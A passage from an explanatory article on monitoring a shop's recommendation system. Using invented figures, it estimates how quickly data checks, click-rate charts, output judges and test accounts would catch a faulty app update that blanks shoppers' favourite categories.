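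The result is different if the server fills in the most common category before it records the data. If that category is normally the favourite of 5% of shoppers, its recorded share rises to 6.9%. This adds only about 0.006 to the PSI, the drift measure, so an alarm set at 0.2 would not go off. Checking each version separately would still reveal the error, because every shopper on the new version would appear to have the same favourite category.

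**What users do.** The overall click rate falls by a third of a standard deviation, which the shop would need about 55 days to detect with the tuned CUSUM chart, or 45 with a 5% holdout. On the new version alone, the drop reaches three standard errors after about 680 sessions, or 50 minutes of average traffic. The shop should wait longer, because people who install an update on the first day may not be typical. By the end of the day, the drop would be too large for such differences to explain easily.

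A judge that sees the recommendations but not shoppers' histories would probably never notice the rows of bestsellers. Suppose instead that a judge with the histories reads 1,000 random lists a day, about 20 of them from the faulty new version, and flags 10% of normal lists and 60% of faulty ones. The number of flagged lists would rise from 100 to about 110 a day, or roughly one standard deviation, and a standard CUSUM chart would take about ten days to detect the change. If the shop counted the flags separately for each version, it would see about 12 of the new version's 20 lists flagged on the first day instead of the expected two. Two test accounts with different histories would expose the fault within an hour, but only if they used the new version, because the shop's website and older versions of the app would still give them good lists.

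Testing the change itself, on a phone with the new version and a known shopper's account, could reveal the fault before release, with no detection delay. Replaying old requests on the ranking server would not reveal it, because those requests still contain the favourite category and the server's code hasn't changed. The recommendation team might not run any test that day, since it hasn't released anything itself.

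| View | A check that fits this fault | A check that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Check the data | Share of blanks: first day | PSI after the server fills in a category: never |
| Watch what users do | Click rate by version: first day | Overall click rate: about 55 days |
| Judge the recommendations | Test accounts on the new version: within an hour | Judge without histories: probably never |
| Test each change | Test phone: before release | Replay of old requests: never |

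All these times are calculated from invented figures, but moderate changes to those figures would not change the order of magnitude. The delay varies more within each row than between the best checks in the four rows. For both clicks and judged lists, looking at the new version separately gives the largest gain.

The estimate for the overall click rate also assumes that the new version stays at 2% of sessions, but most versions spread. Once this one reaches 18%, the overall click rate will be three standard deviations below normal, and even a simple alarm will have a 50% chance of going off that day. If people update quickly, the shop may notice within a week or two, though by then the fault will affect nine times as many shoppers as on the first day. The model will also have trained on their clicks, so, as Shankar and colleagues warn, the recommendations could get worse again when the shop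 releases a corrected app.
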